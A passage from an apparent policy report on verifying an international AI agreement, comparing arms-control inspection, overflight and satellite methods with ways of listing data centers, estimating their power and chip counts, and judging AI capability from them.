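| START, suspect sites | Three listed places on each side | No | 15, shared with routine checks |
| START, special access | Any place | Yes | None |
| New START | No unlisted places except former sites | Not applicable | Not applicable |
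| Vienna Document | An area the size of a large exercise, but not inside restricted installations | Only when the quota is used up | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any place | No, unless the Executive Council stops the request | None |

The right to request a chemical challenge inspection might deter cheating even if no state uses it, but the Syrian case suggests that it does not deter a government with powerful allies. The nuclear record suggests that how easily inspectors can use a right matters more than how strong it is in the treaty text. Under the Additional Protocols, a visit to a suspected site is closer to routine, whereas a state that requests a chemical challenge inspection publicly accuses another state of a grave crime.

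Baker recommends setting up an early, incomplete verification system for AI, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. Under this approach, negotiators of a data center list would include a right of challenge in the first agreement, even if they expected few requests. Waiting for an AI equivalent of the Iraqi program would be risky, because a hidden cluster might finish its work before governments could agree on new rules.

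### What evidence would justify a request?

The CFE Treaty lets a state request a challenge inspection without giving a reason. This protects intelligence sources, but it also lets a state request inspections without any specific suspicion, in the hope of finding something useful. A government could use a data center challenge to get its engineers inside a rival company's laboratory. A data center agreement should therefore ask for some evidence, which could come from several places.

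| Evidence | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the yearly totals | Someone has an undeclared stock | Clerical errors or delayed shipments |
| A large unexplained power supply | The location of a possible site | A factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Images of cooling equipment | The building may hold many computers | An ordinary data center |
| A report from an employee | A location and what is inside | A mistake or a grudge |

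Chip records are the best evidence that something is missing. If a state's totals fall 200,000 Blackwells short, its rival knows that running all of those chips would take about 430 megawatts, enough for one large campus or about 48 sites of 9 megawatts each. The rival can look for power supplies of those sizes, but this search won't find chips that are switched off in a warehouse.

Missile inspectors counted production more directly. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START kept this kind of monitoring for mobile missiles, and any vehicle large enough to carry one had to leave through a single monitored gate. Chips are small enough to leave in a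 van, so the closer equivalent would be MIRI's proposal to track them from the factory onward.

An employee may be the only source who knows both where a hidden site is and what it does. A draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Its Article X would let an international agency inspect suspected sites when it had "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Members could request an inspection, but the agency's council could also act on its staff's analysis. The council would decide whether the evidence was good enough, but a two-country agreement would have no such body. The United States and China could instead require the side requesting an inspection to name two kinds of evidence in general terms, without handing over images or identifying a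 source.

### How large an area, and may the host refuse?

A limit of 65 square kilometers made sense for tanks, which can move between sheds while inspectors are on their way. A data center stays in one place, and in a city an area that size could contain more than a million people. It would be better to limit a request to one property and any other building on the same substation or private fiber link. If a whistleblower could name only a town or an industrial park, the area could be larger, but inspectors could enter only buildings that met the ten-rack test for power and cooling, so they would have no reason to search homes.

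Rules for refusing an inspection are harder to settle, because military and intelligence agencies have computing sites that no government would open to a rival on two hours' notice. Governments might not sign an agreement that forbade refusal, but a state that was cheating could refuse every inspection if doing so had no consequences.

A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building contains hidden AI chips, and a state that is hiding chips always refuses. If honest states turn down half of all requests, a refusal raises the chance to only 18 percent. If they turn down one in five, it rises to 36 percent, and if they turn down one in twenty, to 69 percent. A limit on refusals, such as one a year, would therefore encourage honest states to save their refusal for a site that needed it. It would also force a cheat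 with several hidden sites to open some of them.

The host should also have to back up its assurance with evidence. The CFE rule for the flanks is a good model, because the host could refuse the inspection but still had to show the weapons. At a computing site, the host could let two inspectors read the electricity meter and check the cooling equipment from outside. A reading of 300 kilowatts would rule out a running 9-megawatt data center, if the inspectors could confirm that the building had no second power supply. If the meter showed 9 megawatts, the host would have to open a sample of racks or add the site to its list, if necessary as a site closed to inspection.

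### Should an alarm trigger an inspection automatically?

A state can use these rights, except the one in *Article X*, only if it is willing to accuse another state. Whether inspections happen automatically or only on request is one of the features that affect a treaty's ability to deter cheating, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research center at Uppsala University. In April 2026, the center had about 60 researchers and practitioners spend two days looking for lessons for AI in its arms control data.

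Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In multilateral treaties, international bodies did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. International bodies ran nine of these, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms.

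Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organization for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as readings that operators volunteered. Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation. They argue that the automatic trigger is necessary because states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Their article does not list the cases behind this claim, but Syria, which Russia supported, fits it.

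False alarms are a serious objection, because hidden sites are rare and buildings that resemble them are common. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites that each draw more than 9 megawatts, and four of them are unlisted AI data centers. An alarm that catches 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would go off about 44 times, only three or four of them correctly. A quota of six challenges a year would not cover all 44. If inspectors went only where a second, independent alarm with the same error rates also went off, they would have about four sites to visit, and about three of those would be hidden data centers. But power and cooling are not independent signs, since an ordinary data center would set off both alarms. The second alarm would have to come from something like chip records.

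The team leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be. A secret threshold would look arbitrary to the state under inspection, but if the threshold were published, a cheating state would know how much it could do without crossing it. The threshold would also need frequent changes, since the team expects AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons do.

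Sovereignty is the other main objection. Governments would have to agree in advance to admit foreign inspectors whenever a measurement crossed a threshold, even if their own officials knew the reason was harmless. They would also have to give an international body detailed data on their power grids, which could reveal a lot about their military industry. Much of the data would come from the state under suspicion, which could alter it to prevent an alarm. If the international body relied on a rival state's intelligence instead, an alarm would again amount to an accusation by that rival.

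Another difficulty is that an automatic trigger needs a neutral body to run it. In the team's data on bilateral treaties, states almost always did the inspecting themselves. Automatic inspections are therefore more realistic for a treaty with many members than for a first agreement between the United States and China.

Two rivals could still borrow part of the idea by using the alarm to prompt a request for an explanation. If a site's power use or a state's chip totals crossed an agreed line, the host would have 48 hours to explain, as under the Vienna Document. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the other side could request a visit, though the host could use its one refusal. The rivals could also choose the sites for two of the six yearly visits by lot from the second list, which covers ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Because those sites would be chosen by lot, a government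 could open one to inspectors without conceding that anyone had reason to suspect it.

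## What can be seen from the air and from space?

Much of the evidence used to justify visiting an unlisted site, or to choose which listed site to visit, would come from overhead images. Open Skies flights and government satellites supplied these images for the older agreements. Commercial satellites now supply some of this imagery, and researchers use it to estimate how many chips a data center holds.

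### An Open Skies flight

Each member's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year. The treaty originally set it at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 2 for Portugal. A state's active quota, the number of flights it may conduct, cannot exceed its passive quota, and any two members may fly over each other equally often. The members redistribute the flights every year. If they cannot agree on a state's flights within three weeks, its previous distribution stands, so flights can continue without a new agreement.

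The treaty text published by the Government of Canada describes each step of a flight. At least 72 hours before arriving, the observing state tells the host which airfield it wants to use and roughly how far it will fly, but not where. The host may insist on supplying the aircraft, so that it need not worry about hidden equipment on a visiting plane. If the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host's specialists may inspect it on the ground. Until the observation flight, the sensors stay behind covers that open only from outside the plane.

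At the airfield, the visitors hand over a mission plan with the exact route. The host has four hours to accept it or propose changes, and the flight normally starts at least 24 hours after the visitors submit the plan. The host therefore gets about four days' notice of the flight, but only a day's notice of the route.

An Open Skies flight may cover any point in the country, including airspace closed because it is dangerous. The host can ask for a different altitude or time to keep the plane safe, but its changes may not put any place out of view. These rules are stricter on the host than the CFE Treaty, which lets a host refuse a challenge inspection. An Open Skies host may stop a flight only if it breaks the treaty's rules, and must explain why in writing to every member within seven days. The plane must fly straight between the points in the flight plan and may not circle over a site.

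During the flight, the host has two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. If the host supplied the plane, the visitors get the same number of places. The treaty limits each sensor's ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it could show at a data center |
|---|---|---|
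| Cameras | 30 centimeters | Cooling units, generators and transformers |
| Video cameras | 30 centimeters | Trucks at the loading doors |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimeters | Which cooling units are warm |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 meters | Buildings and cleared land, through cloud or at night |

All of these sensors must be commercially available to every member, and the plane may not carry equipment for recording radio signals. The crew cannot transmit images in flight. Afterward, both sides watch as the crew seals the film or tape, and both are entitled to a set of the images. Any other member can ask for copies.

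A flight can search far more land than a challenge inspection. The radar may cover a strip 25 kilometers wide, so a 5,000-kilometer flight could scan 125,000 square kilometers. That is 1.3 percent of China, or about 1,900 times the largest area allowed for a CFE challenge inspection.

### Helicopters, open garages and a ban on hiding

CFE inspectors can also view a site from a helicopter. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, the host provides and flies the helicopter, which must have room for at least two inspectors and one escort. Flights over one site may last up to an hour in total. The host can keep the helicopter away only from places it calls sensitive points. Inspectors must announce when they intend to take photographs, and they need permission to photograph a sensitive point.

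The host does not have to provide a helicopter at a site smaller than 20 square kilometers, which is a square about 4.5 kilometers on a side. That threshold suits army bases with large training grounds, but it would exempt nearly every data center. An AI agreement could drop the threshold and have the host fly a drone while inspectors watch the screen. At 10 meters per second, a drone could fly the length of a two-kilometer campus 18 times in an hour. The agreement would also need to restrict the rule on sensitive points, because an operator could apply that rule to the chillers and the substation, which inspectors most need to see.

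START also required the host to move its weapons into view. Each side could make seven requests a year, each naming a base for mobile missiles or bombers. The other side then had 12 hours to bring the launchers or aircraft out of their shelters, and had to leave them in the open until 18 hours after the request. That gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them, and analysts could compare the number with the list.

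START, New START and the CFE Treaty also barred states from interfering with each other's national technical means, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser, and from hiding things in ways that impeded verification. But New START allowed shelters that protected weapons from the weather, and the CFE Treaty allows cover that is part of normal training, maintenance or operations.

A data hall also shelters equipment from the weather, so New START's wording would allow the racks to stay indoors. The ban on concealment would mainly keep outdoor equipment visible, but what normally stands outdoors varies by country. Operators in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may put their substations indoors, and Chinese substations are often indoors too. When a state first lists a site, the site's diagram could record which equipment is outdoors, and the state could then give notice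 before covering any of it.

Earlier treaties banned interference with the satellites that governments used for verification, but much of the imagery of data centers comes from companies. The US government can order the American satellite companies it licenses to stop photographing an area. China has its own satellites and would lose little, but a smaller state could lose access to images in a crisis, when it needed them most. An AI agreement could extend the ban to cover interference with commercial satellites and also prohibit such orders.

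### What shows at a data center

Construction is the easiest thing to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow: site clearing, hall planning, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, are enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Before the roof goes on, a sharper image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan.

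Such images can show that a company's account is wrong. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". A treaty that required notice of each construction stage would have to define the stages precisely to avoid this ambiguity.

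Most of the features of a finished site show up at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but each can mislead.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large, pale, flat roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has trucks along its sides |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | Some air-cooled equipment looks much the same |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans may blur at resolutions coarser than 30 centimeters |
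| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | Some large sites have much less backup power than they use |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be off the site |
| Substation | Gray yard with transformers and cables | It may serve a neighbor |

Roof area is a poor guide to computing capacity, because a hall full of AI chips uses far more power than a hall of the same size full of storage servers. Substations are a better guide. At xAI's first Memphis site, an analyst estimated that one substation could deliver about 150 megawatts, because it was about as large as another with that rating. The local utility's figure was also 150 megawatts. But a substation's capacity is the most power it can deliver, and the site may use much less.

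### Epoch AI's database

The most detailed public tracking comes from Epoch AI, a research organization. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity. The estimate for 3 December was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

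As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the search for a data center usually begins with news reports, company announcements and older databases. Analysts then find the site on satellite images and look for building and pollution permits. Sometimes they find other data centers in the process. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In Mississippi they knew only the county, but recognized Amazon's data center from the design of its buildings.

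A government hiding a site would not announce it or publish its permits. The Federation of American Scientists considers commercial imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. Epoch AI's coverage is therefore much better evidence of how well outsiders can check a list of known sites than of whether they would notice a missing one. Most of the half it does not cover is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to track, though together they could hold many chips.

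To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI measures its cooling equipment. The specifications of hundreds of cooling products show how much heat a unit can remove for a given number and size of fans. The calculation is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computers and their network can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

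Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This comparison makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team had tuned it using the same data. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails at Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

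### From chillers to chips in Abilene

OpenAI's campus in Abilene has eight buildings and uses air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. The table gives a worked example for one building. The number of chillers, their capacity and the cooling overhead are illustrative assumptions. The other values are based on Epoch AI's figures and Nvidia's rating of 1.2 kilowatts for this type of Blackwell chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Uncertainty |
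|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 66 chillers × 1.8 megawatts | 119 megawatts | Up to a factor of 2 either way |
| IT power | 119 ÷ 1.15 | 103 megawatts | 74 to 144 megawatts, 80 percent of the time |
| Total power | 103 × 1.43 | 147 megawatts | 139 to 190 megawatts across six estimates |
| Blackwell chips | 103 megawatts ÷ (1.2 kilowatts × 1.74) | 49,000 | 35,000 to 69,000, if the chip type is right |
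| Computing capacity | 49,000 × 2.5 | 123,000 H100-equivalents | 88,000 to 173,000, if the chip type is right |

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by the network and the other parts of the servers. The result is close to the roughly 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives for the first building. The campus's developer, Crusoe, had already reported the 103 megawatts, so this is not a blind test of the method. Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the figure in September 2026, when it reported 618 megawatts for six buildings, an average of 103 each.

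For a site with no such disclosures, a rival would have to rely on the wide ranges in the table. If a state listed 20,000 chips in this building, the rival could tell from the chillers that the number was too low. The rival could not tell if the state listed 40,000, even though the state would be hiding almost a fifth of the chips.

Even an accurate estimate of a data center's cooling capacity can lead to a wrong estimate of its power. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power at 79 megawatts per building, so an analyst relying on the towers alone would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two. Spare towers and allowances for hot weather may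 explain part of the gap.

The type of chip can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene's first two buildings have 206 megawatts and 255,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. Satellite images don't show the chips. If companies haven't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the site and which chips the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

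The two sides would also need to agree on how to convert power into chip counts. With a PUE of 1.4 and the chip figures in the table, a one-gigawatt campus would hold about 340,000 Blackwell chips. The sample entry for such a campus lists 460,000 because it assumes lower overheads. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a government that used the first to check a list based on the second would think its rival had declared 120,000 chips that did not exist. Each entry should therefore give the site's PUE and the power of each type of server.

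### Is the site running?

Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026. A month later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operating at the site, only enough for the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth started operating in May. It estimates an early November start for the last two, assuming that they took as long as an earlier building. A building can look finished for weeks before it is running, and photographs do not show when the chips arrive.

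Small details in satellite images can show that a data center is in use, but not how heavily. In images of the Huawei site, Epoch AI found colored streaks on some of the cooling fans. A satellite records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan can leave such streaks. Analysts also saw cars parked outside and water vapor above some of the towers.

Thermal cameras can also show which equipment is giving off heat. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, sent a photographer up in an airplane to film xAI's first Memphis site with a handheld thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 of the 35 gas turbines were giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes how a journalist later used a drone to do the same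 at the company's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

Thermal satellite images are less sharp. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released an image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, of a bitcoin mine in Texas. The company says it shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, and Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer* reports plans for ten, which could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. That would be often enough to notice when a campus shut down overnight. But a thermal image alone may not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center.

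Exhaust gas is another sign. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, gets its power from the Southaven plant. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the plant's pollution with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans North America hourly. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, too coarse to pick out the plant in a single reading, so they averaged readings over two weeks, rotating them so that the wind directions lined up. They then subtracted the background from before the turbines arrived. When they tested the method on seven power plants that measure their own emissions, it gave results that were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected the Southaven results for this.

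They first detected the plant in December 2025, when it was emitting 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, plus or minus 220. After February 2026 the average was 870, plus or minus 165. Emissions rose later than the number of installed turbines, which suggests that the company was running only some of them. Emissions are therefore useful evidence of when a site starts up, but not a reliable measure of its power. The method also depends on turbines that emit a lot of nitrogen oxides. In late July, only 14 of the 69 turbines had equipment to remove them. If the plant had met the limits in its permit for permanent turbines, about 47 kilograms an hour, they could not have detected it. A site that draws all its power from the grid has no such plume.

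### What would a cooperative flight add?

Companies now sell satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimeters, the sharpest the Open Skies Treaty allows for cameras on its flights, and the country being photographed gets no notice. A recent image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $2,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $2.4 million a year, which most governments could afford. For ordinary photographs, then, flights have little advantage over satellites except that they can pass below clouds.

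The main advantage of an agreed observation flight is that it produces evidence both sides accept. If one government produces a satellite image of an unlisted data center, the other can call it old, altered or misread. An image is harder to dispute when the host's own monitors watched the crew take it and the host has a copy. A government can also show such an image to other states without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Sharing the image would help most when a state wants support for a challenge request.

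The observers can also choose when to fly and combine the flight with other measurements. An inspector could read the electricity meter while the plane passed over the chillers, so both sides would know how much power corresponds to a given amount of heat. Warm equipment would stand out on a cold night. With a day's notice of the route, the operator could switch off some of the racks before the plane arrived, but could not easily take down a row of chillers. The agreement could require operators to keep hourly meter readings for the week before a flight, which would reveal a sudden drop in power use.

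Aircraft are still clearly better than satellites for infrared imaging. A large chiller is about 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide. In a satellite image with 3.5-meter pixels, it is less than one pixel wide and blurs into its neighbors. In an aerial image at the 50-centimeter resolution that Open Skies allows, it covers about 24 by 5 pixels, so an analyst could count the chillers that are working. Companies may object to this level of detail because it would show competitors how heavily they were using each hall.

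States without satellites would benefit too. Under the Open Skies rules, a small country can request copies of images from any member's flight, so it need not rely on a great power's account of them. Commercial imagery has made this access less important, but companies can refuse a customer, and governments can restrict what companies sell. Sharing images would hardly matter in a treaty between only the United States and China, which both have excellent satellites.

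Neither government is in the Open Skies Treaty today, and either might refuse to let the other fly cameras across the whole country just to check data centers. Under one treaty rule, when a flight crosses several states that have formed a group, the crew may have to switch off all sensors between one state's segment and the next. A data center flight could likewise switch on its sensors only near listed sites. That would protect military bases along the way, but the flight could not find unlisted sites. To look for those, the two governments could allow a few flights a year over any route, perhaps using only the 3-meter radar, which would show large new buildings but few military details.

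### What could a data center put on display?

A START display worked because a missile launcher could roll out of its garage. Racks of AI chips can't be moved that easily, so the nearest equivalent is probably to power down a data center hall on request. The observing state would name a hall, and the operator would have 12 hours to shut down its racks and would then keep them off for six hours. An infrared image would show the chillers cooling, and the substation meter would show how much the load had fallen.

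Metering the drop in load when a hall is shut down for display would give a much better figure for its power than counting fans. At Abilene, shutting down one building should reduce the campus's load by about 147 megawatts out of nearly 1,180. If the combined error in the meter reading and the estimated overheads were within 5 percent, the estimate for the building would narrow from 35,000–69,000 Blackwell chips to about 47,000–52,000. Inspectors would still have to confirm the type of chip. They also would not learn what the operator was running elsewhere during the display, and the operator can restart the hall as soon as the display ends.

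The display would cost about $900,000 if 49,000 chips sat idle for six hours at a rental price of, say, $3 an hour per chip. If the building was part of a training run across the whole campus, the other seven buildings might have to stop as well, which would bring the cost to about $7 million. Operators could reduce the cost by scheduling displays during maintenance, but the observers would then lose the choice of timing. A shorter test would also be enough for measuring power, because the meter responds at once, while the chillers take longer to cool.

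A display during construction would cost much less. The builders could leave part of the roof off until a satellite or aircraft had photographed the floor, so a rival could see how many rows of racks the hall would hold. The operator could still change the layout later, but a large increase would need more power and cooling equipment, much of which would be visible outside.

When the two sides scrapped bombers under START, they left the cut-up aircraft in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. If a state says it has closed a data center hall, the operator could likewise disconnect the hall's chillers and transformers and leave them on the ground outside for 90 days. Reinstalling them would probably take weeks, and a satellite would have a good chance of seeing the work. But the operator could truck the racks away on the first night, so inspectors would have to count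 them before the operator disconnected anything.

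## What would a correct list reveal about AI capability?

A government with a complete, verified list of a rival's sites would know how many AI chips the rival has, but it could still badly misjudge how capable the rival's AI is. This is the main objection to using arms control treaties as a template, and it rests on three premises. Missile lists worked because the missiles they counted were themselves the threat. AI chips are general-purpose, so a count does not show whether they are training a dangerous model, serving customers or standing idle. Developers also keep finding better methods, which make AI more capable without any new sites.

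### Was the missile itself the threat?

The first premise is mostly true. A missile's range and the number of warheads it can carry depend on its type, and neither changes while the missile stands in a silo. A government that knew the types and numbers of missiles therefore knew most of what it needed to know.

But the count sometimes failed to reflect the threat. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and both then fitted several warheads to each missile, so the threat grew while the count stayed the same. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Governments accepted such approximate measures when they understood the error and expected it to stay fairly stable, but the error in judging AI capability from a count of chips changes every year.

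### What are the chips doing?

The second premise is true, since an operator can switch the same chips between training and serving customers. A power meter can show that a hall is in use, but high power use doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of work because both need a lot of power. A rival could look for patterns over time instead, since customer traffic tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run may continue for weeks. An operator could obscure these patterns by mixing the two kinds of work.

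A state could use chips that normally serve customers to run thousands of AI agents on weapons research or on AI research itself. A rival worried about that would want to know the total number of chips, regardless of their current use.

### How well does computing predict capability?

Developers build a leading model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Researchers measure pretraining with a number called loss:

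loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. Loss usually falls predictably as developers use more computing and data, which is one reason governments use computing as a stand-in for capability.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

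What a site list would have shown depends on why the models improved. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using spare computing capacity it already had. In that case, a list would have shown the capacity before the models improved, but not when the improvement would come. If the models improved because of a sudden advance in methods, a list would have given no warning.

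The jump may also be partly an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample was small, and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during the period, which can affect the scores. The break in the loss trend does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR researchers have since hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

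Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* points out (Kaplan, 2026; Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem before answering.

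Reinforcement learning also runs on AI chips, so a chip count, unlike a measure of loss, covers both stages of training. The count is still only a rough guide to capability. A tenfold difference in computing capacity between two states would probably matter a great deal, but a rival could not safely conclude much from a 20 percent difference.

### How fast do methods improve?

The third premise is also true, but estimates of the effect vary widely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing needed in 2019 for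 the same result, an average improvement of 1.9-fold a year. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite would compound to a factor of about 730 over the same six years.

Scale may explain part of this gap. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a leading model needs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs, or even make them worse, and become more valuable as runs grow. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. This weakens the objection, because a state with a small hidden site would gain less from such methods than a rival with a large listed campus.

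AI may also speed up the search for better methods. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) estimates that extra research labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing slowing it, though it considers such a shortage plausible later. If none occurs, two states with identical lists could have very different AI because one automated its research sooner.

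### Two 100-megawatt sites

Chips of different ages add another source of error. Suppose a state lists two sites that each draw 100 megawatts, 80 of which power the racks. One site opened with Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020, and the other has Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The A100 figures are approximate and include each chip's share of the server.

| | Older site | Newer site |
|---|---|---|
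| Chip | A100 | Blackwell |
| Power per chip | 0.8 kilowatts | 1.74 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 46,000 |
| Speed compared with an H100 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 32,000 | 115,000 |
| Time for the same training run | 216 days | 60 days |

A satellite analyst who measured only power would rate the two sites as equal, and an inspector who only counted chips would rank them in the wrong order. A list that gives each chip's type prevents both errors, which is a good reason to insist on that field even though companies regard it as a trade secret.

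Better methods could let the older site match what the newer one can do today in about 14 months if efficiency triples each year, or in two years if it grows 1.9 times a year. But the newer site can use the same methods, so it would still be 3.6 times ahead. A list is therefore more useful for comparing two sites, or two states with similar methods, than for judging what either can build.

### What the list still shows

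A complete list sets an upper bound on how much computing a rival can do, which is useful even if the list does not measure capability. At eight-bit precision and half their maximum speed, the gigawatt campus's 460,000 Blackwell chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A government could plan for a worst case in which its rival used all of them for one model. It would have to revise its estimate of what such a model could do as methods improved.

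The bound is useless for checking a low limit. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the same campus would pass that level in about 15 minutes, so a list could never show that a state with such a campus had obeyed the ban.

A list would also show surges. If a state's total rose from 2 million to 2.8 million chips of the same type in a year, its capacity would have grown by 40 percent, and notices of construction would have given the rival months of warning. The rival would get no warning if the state moved existing chips from one use to another. If 60 percent of the 2.8 million chips were serving customers, the state could switch up to 1.7 million chips to training without changing its list. The rival could at least use the list to judge how large that reserve might be.

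Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this kind of reserve an overhang. They also describe an overhang of ideas. If developers agreed to stop training at a certain loss but continued their research, they would accumulate better, unused methods. Capabilities could then jump if the agreement ended or someone stole the methods. A site list would not show those methods.

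### From counting chips to checking their use

To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need evidence about individual computing jobs, or workloads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into four claims that an inspecting state would have to check.

| Claim to check | How a site list helps |
|---|---|
| The operator has described its workloads accurately | It does not |
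| Those workloads follow the rules | It does not |
| Known data centers have no large undeclared workloads | It gives the capacity that the workloads must account for |
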